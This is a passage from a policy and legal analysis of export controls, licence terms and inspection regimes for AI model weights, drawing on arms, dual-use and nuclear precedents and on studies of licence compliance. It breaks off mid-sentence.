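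The letter cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, covers exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second choice odd, because the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

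The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had considered the risk of diversion and that Lutnick judged the safeguards appropriate. Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June a third letter ended the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The list of approved organisations, which applied for only four days, was the closest the episode came to ordinary export practice because it involved named recipients and an assessment of diversion.

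### Whether hosted access is an export

The episode was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It also exposed a basic disagreement about what such controls cover. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on the weights, on dangerous answers the model produces, and on any use of the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to model weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the *Harvard Law Review* essay also says that giving someone access to them probably counts as releasing technology. Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control limited to weights would not have affected Anthropic's ordinary users. It would have affected mainly the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw.

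The argument that using a model is not an export rests partly on the department's past positions. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of software as outside its controls if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. But a legislature may also pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power, so the opinions are probably better evidence.

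The wording of the regulations supports the same conclusion. Under the rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a release has to reveal the technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the model's design.

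Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal more than they seem to, because a developer can collect a very large number of them and train another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that computers execute. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good legal argument, but it does little to address the practical danger if distillation turns out to be much easier than reconstructing source code.

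Existing rules more firmly support controls on individual answers, since the definition of controlled technology doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several types of military equipment. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the institute's paper, concludes that a company running a closed model is the exporter of its answers, even if the user tricked the model into giving them.

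That reasoning is little help with downloaded models, because no American company sends the answer when someone abroad runs a copy on their own machine. It also doesn't clearly justify the June letter, which named the two models but didn't mention any particular answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, but lifting them did not settle whether remote use is an export. This dispute matters less for weights given to named customers, because the government would have a good argument that delivering them abroad is an export. It would still need a list entry, a catch-all control or a letter that required a licence.

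### The rules and arrangements that remain

Without 4E091, American export law has no general entry for model weights. The older tests still apply to models built for listed products, and the catch-all controls still apply to dangerous end uses. Commerce can also send another letter. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce might eventually write a more precise control, using a temporary category for technologies not yet on the list.

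A less formal system has developed alongside these rules. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that envisaged the government reviewing advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order expressly states that it does not create a mandatory licence. Later that month, however, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved about 20 partners, and that no American company had previously launched a leading model under a government-managed access list.

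The administration reportedly completed the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. The events of June make that easy to believe, because a company that has seen the government stop a competitor's product within hours has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order's terms on licences.

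The arrangement is, however, a weak basis for end-use monitoring. It works before release and concerns who may use a model, while end-use monitoring depends on known conditions that continue after delivery. It has also been most visible with hosted models, which suppliers already control the most. No comparable arrangement applies to a company that sends weights to a foreign customer and wants to know what happens to them.

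Other governments have so far left similar gaps. China's October 2026 proposal, for example, would approve open-source technologies automatically. SIPRI recommends adding entries for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or European Union lists and extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations. These changes could help with specialised models and licensed weights, but it is not clear that either would cover a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

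### Control after publication

Export law may still have some use after model weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, meaning things that a user of the model still has to obtain from someone the law can reach.

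A published model file is a poor target for export controls because anyone can get another copy. Computing power is a better target, and the November 2026 rule already restricts some foreign companies' access to it. Expert help may also be a suitable target. SIPRI notes that the definition of technology includes technical assistance as well as documents, so an engineer who helped a foreign weapons programme adapt an open model could need a licence for that help even though the model was free.

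Export controls might also cover private models derived from published ones. The software test covers programs "specially designed or modified" for a listed product. If a company retrained a published model to operate a controlled weapon and sold the result to a foreign army, the original's publication would not obviously exempt the new version. Officials could examine the company's customer, contract and product, much as they could with any other arms exporter.

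All these controls depend on a transaction. They could make it harder to turn an open model into a specialised weapon, and a large training project might attract attention because of the chips it needed. But someone who removes a downloaded model's refusals at home may need no further transaction. The modified model has no special connection with any listed product, so it would probably fall outside the software test even if its maker sent it abroad. Khawam's argument is therefore more persuasive for large or specialised projects than for the removal of safeguards.

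### The free-speech objection

If controls work poorly after weights are published, a government might require a licence before publication. In the United States, this would face a free-speech objection under the First Amendment. The objection is that weights are a form of expression, or at least a means of producing it, and that a licensing office would decide who may share them. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something or make them ask permission first. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the existing exemption for published material reflects the same constitutional values.

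One reply is that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, as Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D*. A researcher who publishes an algorithm communicates an idea that others can read and discuss, but hardly anyone could learn anything by reading billions of numbers. The comparison isn't perfect, since people also publish weights so that others can study them with software.

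Even so, Mark and Scher do not think this solves the problem. They regard restrictions on open release and on access to hosted models as an administrative form of prior restraint. They also think the First Amendment probably protects model-generated text, which may be why restricting a model could raise the issue even if its weights are not protected. They reach this conclusion even though they are looking for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI and would presumably have preferred an easier answer.

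Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, since a court could strike down an entire system designed on the assumption that they are not. The June directive would be a bad template, because Commerce issued it in private and, Anthropic complained, without specific details of the security concern. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

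Using another law might not avoid the difficulty. The statute behind most American sanctions gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions but bars controls on "informational materials". Legion LegalTech argues in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers belong in that category.

The constitutional objection is strongest against a ban on open-weight release, where the licence requirement would obstruct a developer who wants to address the public. It seems weaker when a company delivers weights to one foreign customer under a confidential contract, which resembles an ordinary sale of technology. A licence condition against removing safeguards would also restrict the customer's use of the product more than it restricts publication. Constitutional law, like the publication exemption, therefore seems to leave governments most room to monitor weights whose supplier has already chosen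 to limit who receives them.

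## Promises not to pass on or alter what was supplied

Recipients of American arms promise to keep them secure and to limit their use and transfer. These promises can be so detailed that, according to GAO, the wrong kind of lock on a storeroom door could be a breach. A supplier of licensed weights could ask for much the same promises, but it would also need a promise not to alter the weights.

### Consent to transfers and changes of use

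According to DSCA, an arms recipient needs the State Department's written consent to dispose of an item or change its use, as well as to transfer it. A government may hand the item to its own officers, employees and agents, but "agent" means only a freight forwarder, so a repair company doesn't count. Displaying an old weapon in a museum is a change of use, and stripping one for parts is disposal if the parts leave the ministry's control or no longer serve national defence.

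The request form has 15 entries, including the reason for the transfer, the proposed recipient and, for significant military equipment, the serial numbers. The new recipient must make the same kinds of promise as the old one, signed by an official who can bind the entire government. If the new recipient is a private company, the government with authority over it must also give assurances. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also provides for written approval when someone wants to re-export arms bought commercially, or to change their use or user.

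These promises can also cover what the recipient makes. The Congressional Research Service describes manufacturing licence agreements, which allow a foreign company to produce American-designed arms abroad. American regulations require these agreements to restrict the transfer of anything produced from the supplied technical data.

Alteration is harder to deal with. In 2009 American officials suspected Pakistan of modifying Harpoon anti-ship missiles, which it had bought in the 1980s, to hit targets on land. According to elEconomista's *White House claims Pakistan modified US-made missiles*, the suspicion arose because intelligence agencies detected an unannounced missile test. Pakistan denied this and said it had developed the missile itself. A company accused of altering licensed weights could likewise say it had developed the model itself, and there would be no equivalent of the missile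 test to raise suspicion in the first place.

Dual-use goods carry looser conditions, most of which come from the law rather than from anything the buyer signs. The Export Administration Regulations continue to apply to an American item after it leaves the United States. Sending it on to a third country is a re-export, and changing its user or use within the same country is also a regulated transfer. But the holder needs permission only if the new destination, user or use requires a licence, or if a condition of the original licence requires it. A German factory, for example, can often resell an American machine tool to a neighbouring factory without permission.

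The regulations also cover some foreign products with American parts. The usual threshold is 25 per cent controlled American content by value, or 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted destinations. This threshold would be hard to apply to a derivative model, because nearly all the information in a fine-tuned model may come from the original weights, while most of its commercial value may come from the customer's data. The unenforced entry 4E091 avoided this calculation by keeping foreign-made weights controlled after fine-tuning.

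### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear suppliers have dealt with derivative products for decades. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a government can separate and use in a bomb. A promise that covered only the uranium would leave out the plutonium, which is more dangerous.

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which sets the terms for American nuclear cooperation agreements, extends the main promises to material produced with what the United States supplied. If a country puts its own uranium into an American-supplied reactor, the resulting plutonium is covered. The recipient needs American consent to send this material elsewhere or to reprocess it, which means separating out the plutonium. It also needs consent to alter plutonium, highly enriched uranium or used fuel "in form or content", a phrase that would also describe fine-tuning an AI model quite well.

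Asking permission for every change would be a heavy burden on an ordinary customer. Nuclear suppliers partly solve this problem by giving consent in advance. Under an agreement that took effect in 1988, the United States let Japan reprocess fuel at listed plants without asking each time. A model supplier could similarly approve some kinds of fine-tuning in advance, such as adding a language, and require a request for anything else.

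Mixing is another problem in both fields. Australia attaches conditions to the uranium it exports, but nobody can tell which atoms in a foreign fuel rod are Australian. Its officials therefore track an equivalent quantity through each stage of processing and, when material from several countries is mixed, apply the conditions to a proportionate share. This would not work when people merge two models by averaging their weights, because a supplier can't sensibly require half of the merged model to keep its safeguards. The licence would have to cover the whole model.

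The guidelines that the main nuclear suppliers published in 1978 also tried to control the copying of supplied technology. A country that received an enrichment or reprocessing plant had to accept inspections at any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period, so the supplier did not need to prove copying. A similar presumption could help a model supplier whose customer soon produces a suspiciously similar model, but it would be unfair to a customer with a capable research team. Few companies would agree to it unless the period was short.

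These terms are stricter than those suppliers used in the 1950s, largely because of what India did with the CIRUS reactor. Canada agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. The Canadian agreement also covered the reactor's products, so it already had a clause on derived material. But it did not define "peaceful" or provide for international inspections, since the International Atomic Energy Agency did not yet exist.

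India separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and exploded it in an underground test in May 1974. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for excavation. Canada and the United States had each told India beforehand that they would regard such a test as a breach. In 1971 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi replied to Canada that neither side could change their mutual obligations on its own.

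Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days but could not recover the plutonium. Later agreements closed the gap in the earlier terms by prohibiting any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. They also gave the United States the right to demand the return of what it had supplied if the recipient exploded one.

A licence that requires "responsible" use of a model would invite the same kind of dispute. A company that removed a model's refusals might say, perhaps truthfully, that it was testing its own defences against hackers. The supplier would do better to name the prohibited alteration and ban it whatever its purpose. It would have to do this before delivery, because a recipient who already has the weights has little reason to accept stricter terms. A breach of a model licence could also go unnoticed, whereas the breach of the vague 1956 promise was obvious to everyone.

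### What AI licences require

Many developers already attach conditions to weights, including weights that anyone can download. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examines licences with behavioural-use clauses, which prohibit particular uses such as harassment or disinformation. Of the 1.7 million Hugging Face models in the study, almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12 per cent of these licensed models carried behavioural-use clauses, while 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's V2 and V3 had behavioural-use clauses, but Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did not.

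Some licences also regulate derivative models. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a model derived from it must include a copy of Google's terms. Under those terms, a model trained on Gemma's outputs to behave similarly is a derivative, even if its maker never handled Gemma's weights. This resembles the nuclear rule on produced material but goes further in one respect, because it applies even when only the model's behaviour is copied to a different set of weights.

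Recent versions of Meta's policy for Llama prohibit the removal of safety measures, and Google's policy for Gemma prohibits attempts to get around them. Both companies' terms also require users to delete the model if the agreement ends. These terms already include some of the promises that a monitoring scheme would need. But Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose makers have deliberately removed safeguards, and many of these are presumably derived from Llama or Gemma. This suggests that the terms achieve little when the supplier doesn't know who has agreed to them.

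### Whether recipients keep the terms

Most of the evidence concerns the duty to pass terms on, because researchers can check compliance from public pages. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of original models and their fine-tuned derivatives across 320,065 pairs. The licence changed in about 15 per cent of them, usually to something looser. When Gemma's licence changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences with no restrictions on use. Not all of the other 85 per cent show restrictions being passed on, because some of the original models already had permissive licences with few terms to lose.

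The losses look much worse when software developers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The researchers confirmed that each project loaded the model, then compared the two licences. In 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links between models and projects, the licences conflicted. Most of the conflicts involved a model with an AI-specific licence in a project with a permissive one. Only 0.4 per cent of links from models with AI-specific licences led to projects that kept a licence of that type.

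These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. The result depends heavily on the table of rules used to decide which licences conflict. Under the European Union's table, which wasn't designed for AI licences, the rate was only 3.2 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues also note that an application's own code can have a different licence as long as the model's terms come with it. And a program that loads a model need not contain it, since the user's computer often downloads the weights from Hugging Face, which still displays the original licence.

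Carelessness seems to explain much of the problem. The same researchers found that 86.4 per cent of the conflicts in applications could have been avoided by choosing a different licence for the project. A follow-up paper, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. Where the model had come with proper notices, only 5.75 per cent of applications kept them. Developers gain little by leaving out a notice, so most were probably not trying to evade anything.

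Suppliers were careless too. About 96 per cent of the models labelled with a permissive licence did not include its full text. A developer who wants to enforce licence conditions should at least include them with the model.

None of these studies measured whether people obeyed the restrictions on use or left the safeguards alone. McDuff and colleagues explain that software can scan a program to see which model it contains, but is much less able to find out what people do with the model. They say that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking" and suggest, among other measures, public channels for reporting violations.

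### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of an AI licence came to light because the people responsible published a paper about it. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process military intelligence, and called the result ChatBIT. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

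Meta's terms prohibited military use. A company director called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized", but because the model was public, Meta had few ways to enforce its terms. The practical harm may have been small. ChatBIT's extra training data was only 100,000 military dialogue records, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that this could have achieved much. Reuters could not confirm what the system could do. The case is still good evidence about detection, because Meta appears to have depended on the researchers' own account, which a military laboratory that wanted to hide its work could choose not to publish.

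Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* reports that Meta soon afterwards began to allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, while still prohibiting China's army from using it. The prohibition probably had little effect, since Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged in June that year that the foreign models used by the Chinese military very likely still included Meta's.

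By then the Chinese military could also choose from good domestic models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 in which the military explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from that year, and only one that mentioned Qwen. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one notice for a cyber operations training system that could work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack". DeepSeek's earlier licence had prohibited military use, but the company released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction.

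The models that people modify most now bind users to fewer promises. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 on Llama. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), published by a US congressional commission, still ranked Qwen first in March 2026. If a Qwen model has an ordinary open-source licence, a developer can remove its refusals without breaking any promise to Alibaba.

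### A clause with four duties

A supplier that knows its customer can set stricter terms. Suppose a developer licenses its weights to a foreign engineering company with several thousand employees. The company agrees not to give anyone else a copy of the weights or weaken the safeguards, and it agrees to admit inspectors and delete the model on demand.

The company would breach the duty not to copy if an employee sent the file to a sister company or a contractor. The contract would have to say which copies are allowed, because running a large model normally involves several, and backups add more. The arms rule on agents shows why the wording matters. If "employees and agents" includes every consultant and cloud provider, the duty means little, but if it excludes them, the company may soon be in breach. The supplier would normally not learn of a forbidden copy unless the file appeared in public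 or somebody who knew about it talked.

The duty not to weaken safeguards first needs a definition. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so a ban on any loss would put honest customers in breach. Banning only intentional removal would require proof of an engineer's intent. A better version might require the company to test each derivative model with an agreed set of dangerous requests, and the model would have to refuse nearly as many as the original did. The company would also have to keep any separate filters running. Breaches would then be measurable, but the company's own engineers would do the measuring.

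Refusing to admit inspectors is the easiest breach to detect, because the inspectors witness it themselves. The contract could treat a refusal, or a long unexplained delay, as sufficient grounds to end the licence, so that the supplier would not have to prove what the company was hiding. A company that admits inspectors may still have broken its other promises.

A supplier can watch a company delete a model and still not know whether it has complied. American military staff must witness the destruction of the most sensitive arms, and once they have seen a missile cut up, they know it is gone. Watching an engineer delete a file proves only that one copy no longer exists. The company could keep another on a disconnected drive, or keep a derivative model and argue that the demand covered only the original. The deletion clause should therefore name derivative models and backups, and require a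 senior manager to certify that they are gone. A false certificate would at least expose that manager to personal consequences.

For three of the four duties, the people best placed to see a breach work for the customer, which makes protection for whistleblowers more useful. In a large commercial company, dozens of engineers might know that a model had lost its safeguards, and some will eventually leave. Whistleblowers are much less likely to come from a small team in a military laboratory.

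A clause against passing on or altering the model would make little sense for hosted access or open-weight release. After an open release, the supplier could still prohibit the removal of safeguards and act on violations that people publish under their own names.

### Why ask for promises that are hard to check

Such a clause can be useful even if some breaches go undetected. Many of the customers for licensed weights would be banks, hospitals and manufacturers, which have assets a court can seize and reputations to protect. Their lawyers read contracts, and an engineer who wants to remove a model's refusals may need a colleague's approval. A written prohibition gives that colleague a reason to say no. It will do much less to restrain a shell company or an intelligence service.

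A promise also encourages honest recipients to report problems. In the Defense Department's records, GAO found 15 incidents in which foreign partners reported lost items, storage problems or modifications, slightly more than the 12 that officials learned about from the news and social media. Officials warned that some partners are more willing to report than others. Still, when a model loses its safeguards by accident, self-reporting may be the most realistic way to find out, especially if the contract lets the customer repair the model without penalty.

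The promise lets a supplier that discovers misuse end the licence and sue, when it might otherwise have no legal complaint at all. Jewitt and colleagues point out that courts have treated the conditions of open-source licences as enforceable under copyright law. This is less certain to work for weights, because copyright normally protects human authorship and weights are produced by a training process. If copyright doesn't apply, the supplier has to rely mainly on the contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it and so wouldn't cover someone who received a leaked copy. This is a strong reason to make the original customer liable for leaks, and to require anyone who receives a copy with permission to sign the same terms, as the State Department does with arms.

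Suppliers may also be reluctant to enforce the terms against paying customers. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to specify prohibited modifications in their licences, including fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards, and to enforce those terms. They warn that developers might respond by forbidding too much and discouraging useful work. A regulator that relied entirely on developers might also be unable to act directly against a customer when the developer did nothing. If the law required an export licence for licensed weights, a government could put the same duties in that licence, so that the customer would answer to the state as well as to the supplier.

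## Inspections before and after delivery

A promise not to pass on or alter something is more useful if the supplier can check whether the recipient has kept it. For arms and dual-use goods, officials check by visiting the recipient, usually after delivery. American agencies publish figures on how often they visit and what they find, which give some idea of what visits to the holders of model weights could achieve.

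### One check from start to finish

A BIS check begins with a specialist searching export records for suspicious shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined how this worked for Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, after the United States had tightened controls on both. BIS was already refusing licences for high-risk items going directly to either country, so the specialists concentrated on goods that might reach them through other countries.

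The bureau issues priorities for choosing targets, but most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about them or did not use them. One specialist searched for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a formal risk assessment. They searched millions of records largely by hand in spreadsheets, because the bureau's software could not combine data from different sources or suggest targets.

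Once the bureau has approved a target, the specialist asks the exporter for the licence, the invoice, the shipping papers and, if possible, photographs of the goods. An officer arranges the visit with the local American embassy. The bureau gives notice, so the buyer often knows that somebody is coming. The officer tries to establish whether the company is genuine, whether it received the goods, and whether it has since used them up or sent them abroad, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating, but a supervisor makes the final decision.

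One of the Russia-related checks concerned a company supposedly based in Hong Kong. The company did not respond to the bureau's request and turned out to have no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to the public Unverified List, which would have brought closer scrutiny of its later purchases. Nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

Specialists are supposed to put the parties to an unverified check on an internal watch list within days, but they have often failed to do so. The auditors reviewed 94 unverified checks and found 15 parties that specialists had never added and another 19 added only after the auditors asked. The longest delay was 706 days. The bureau attributed the problem to its workload at the height of the new sanctions.

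Supervisors also had little evidence when they decided on ratings. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the bureau's case system. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of these. For seven checks, they could find no documents, not even the trip report.

### What the ratings mean

The bureau conducted 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus in those two years. It rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so officers failed to reach a conclusion more than twice as often as they found signs of a breach. (The Senate subcommittee's staff counted 1,304 checks on diversion to Russia in the same period. The auditors included only checks that the case system identified as primarily about the two countries, which may explain the difference.)

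A favourable rating seems to mean only that officials have detected no violations, which is how the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes it. The inspector general defines it as full compliance with the licence and the regulations, but an officer who spends a few hours at a factory can't rule out every breach.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which covers commercial arms sales, reports only favourable and unfavourable results. In fiscal 2025 the department began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 per cent of them unfavourable. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the leading reasons were:

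| Reason for an unfavourable result, fiscal 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 |
| Derogatory information about the foreign party, or an unreliable party | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or the receipt of goods | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 9 |
| No secure storage | 5 |

The counts for these reasons add up to 118, but 27 per cent of 350 is about 95, so some cases presumably had more than one reason. Most of the reasons concern cooperation, reputation or paperwork. A company that refuses to answer questions may be hiding a diversion, or it may have cancelled the order and lost interest. BIS would probably call many of these cases unverified.

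Proven diversion is much rarer than an unfavourable check. In fiscal 2022 the State Department closed 226 Blue Lantern checks, of which 67 were unfavourable. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reports that officials identified three unauthorised re-exports or retransfers among them and documented no actual or potential diversion. They referred seven cases to the department's compliance office. In fiscal 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, unauthorised re-export or retransfer accounted for four of 123 unfavourable results.

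Blue Lantern has found few proven diversions partly because some of its checks take place before the department grants a licence or the exporter ships the goods, when the buyer has nothing to divert. If officials discover that a buyer doesn't exist and the department refuses the licence, the programme has worked well without catching a diversion. A low number of proven diversions is therefore consistent with a useful programme, but also with officials missing most diversions.

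These rates also don't show how common violations are in the arms trade as a whole, because officials choose cases that already look risky. The U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* requires the monitoring programme to follow, as far as practicable, the standards for identifying high-risk exports. If officials became better at spotting bad buyers, the unfavourable rate would rise even if buyers behaved as before.

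The regional figures are also a reason for caution. The unfavourable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 per cent in fiscal 2024 to 50 per cent in fiscal 2025, while the rate for sub-Saharan Africa fell from 40 to 10 per cent. Only about 4 per cent of the checks begun in 2025, or roughly 16, were in South and Central Asia, so a handful of cases could have produced most of the rise there.

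### How much of the trade gets a visit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers a much larger trade with not many more people. Of its 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, all but 54 took place after shipment. BIS says officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of all the checks. It had 11 such officers in nine countries in mid-2024, according to the Senate subcommittee. Each also covers the surrounding region. Travelling teams of two agents carry out checks in countries outside these regions. They usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week but may return only every two or three years.

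In fiscal 2022 and 2023, the bureau carried out only five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia, although public reporting had identified companies in both countries as helping Russia obtain American chips. Four large American chipmakers together exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021. Officials told the subcommittee that they would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers. In a separate review of firearms exports, GAO recommended that the Commerce Department address personnel gaps and potentially conflicting duties in its monitoring.

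China is a harder test because the trade is so large. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published seven weeks after the Russia audit, covers China and Hong Kong. It lists 642 post-shipment verifications among 9,349,553 exports from fiscal 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 shipments. The auditors describe the yearly coverage as "less than 1 percent", but in 2024 it was just under one hundredth of 1 percent.

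That comparison is somewhat unfair to the bureau, because the total covers all exports to China and Hong Kong, many of which were presumably of no use to any weapons programme. Coverage of sensitive goods must be better, but the audit doesn't give a separate figure for them.

The bureau also lost track of some of the checks it had ordered. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Those 23 covered goods worth about $1.75 million, which the bureau had selected because of concerns such as military users or weapons of mass destruction. The other 76 had stayed open past the bureau's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Specialists normally have ten days to submit a favourable result to a supervisor and five days to submit an unfavourable one.

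Because the results were not processed, specialists failed to open preliminary investigations in five cases and failed to add Chinese parties to the watch list in 13. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to open each file to see whether a check is overdue. The bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations and has since put the parties in the 13 cases on the watch list, begun investigating them, or both.

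European programmes are smaller. Since November 2012, Switzerland has been able to reserve a right of inspection when it licenses arms exports. According to *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), a dossier from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), Swiss officials had carried out 65 post-shipment verifications in 40 countries, or about five a year. In 2024 they carried out checks in Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India. SECO approved 1,914 applications to export arms that year. It notes that Switzerland is one of the few countries that check arms exports on site.

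A right of inspection still depends on the host's cooperation during the visit. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* describes a visit in February 2025 at which Jordan did not allow the Swiss to inspect certain weapons. The inspectors found "no trace" of some others. The visit was still useful because the Swiss government learned something about Jordan's promises that it could not have learned from the paperwork.

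Before licensing small arms exports to most countries outside the European Union and NATO, Germany requires the recipient state to agree to later inspections. The German federal government reports inspection visits to Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil in 2025 (Bundesregierung, 2026).

### The odds of finding a diverted shipment

In fiscal 2024, BIS chose 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification. Suppose that buyers had diverted 1,000 of those shipments, an invented figure because nobody knows the real one. A shipment chosen at random for a check would then have about a 0.056 per cent chance (1,000 in 1,786,369) of being a diverted one.

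The chance that all 174 checks would miss is (1 − 0.00056)^174, or about 0.91. So the bureau would have only about a 9 per cent chance of visiting even one of the 1,000.

Targeting improves these odds. If a specialist could narrow the list to a tenth of its length, about 179,000 shipments, without losing any of the diverted ones, each check would be ten times as likely to involve a diverted shipment. The table shows the effect of this and of better targeting, still with 174 checks and 1,000 diversions.

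| Improvement over random choice | Diverted shipments visited, on average | Chance of visiting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 62% |
| 30 times | 2.9 | 95% |
| 100 times | 9.7 | over 99% |

Good targeting therefore makes it very likely that officers will visit at least one diverter. But even a hundredfold improvement would leave about 990 of the 1,000 diverted shipments unvisited. A specialist would also have to narrow nearly 1.8 million shipments to about 18,000 without dropping any diverted ones, which seems hard to do with spreadsheets.

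The calculation doesn't account for how much each visit achieves. A visit can miss a violation, because the officer may be shown the right machine and never learn that the company bought a second one. But a single visit can also expose a shell company that has ordered hundreds of shipments, and the bureau can then block all of its future orders. Some buyers may also behave better because they fear a visit. The size of these effects is unknown, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that the bureau has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

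For dual-use goods, the main constraint is the number of visits. More officers and better software would help, and much more could be done on both.

### Visiting the holder of a model

A supplier of licensed weights might have a few dozen customers, and it would know where each of them was. A travelling team that can do 25 to 30 ordinary checks in a week could probably visit all of them once a year, even if checks of computer systems took several times as long. Few exporters of chips or machine tools could come close to that coverage.

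But a visit does not reveal a modified model unless two further things happen. The inspector has to be looking at the modified copy, and a test has to show that somebody has modified it. The chance of catching a modification is therefore

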